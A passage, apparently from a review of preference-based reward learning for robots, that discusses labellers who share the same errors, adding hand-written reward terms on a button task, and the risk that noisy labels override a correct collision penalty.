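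People also make more mistakes on pairs that are hard to tell apart, and they too can miss a ball that is almost hidden. But Li and colleagues did not ask people to label the same pairs, so their study can't show whether people and AI models fail on the same ones. If they do, a project can't use one to check the other. Asking the same AI model nine times also doesn't replace nine independent labellers, because the model will tend to repeat its mistakes.

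### Adding what the labels leave out

If all the labellers miss the same thing, the missing information has to come from another source. A demonstration in which the arm keeps clear of the cans could supply it, though Huang and colleagues did not test TREND on shared errors.

An engineer can also write part of the reward by hand. Cao and colleagues start with a rough version and use people's comparisons to learn a correction to it. On the button task, adding a simple reward for moving the gripper to the button and the button to its target raised success from 16.0% to 98.8% when 10% of labels were reversed, and from 2.3% to 46.0% when 15% were reversed.

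When Cao and colleagues gave the robot the exact opposite of a useful hand-written reward, the labels overrode it and the robot still learned the button task. But labels from people who overlook collisions could override a correct collision penalty in the same way. An engineer can avoid this by fitting the reward model to the labels first and adding the penalty afterwards.
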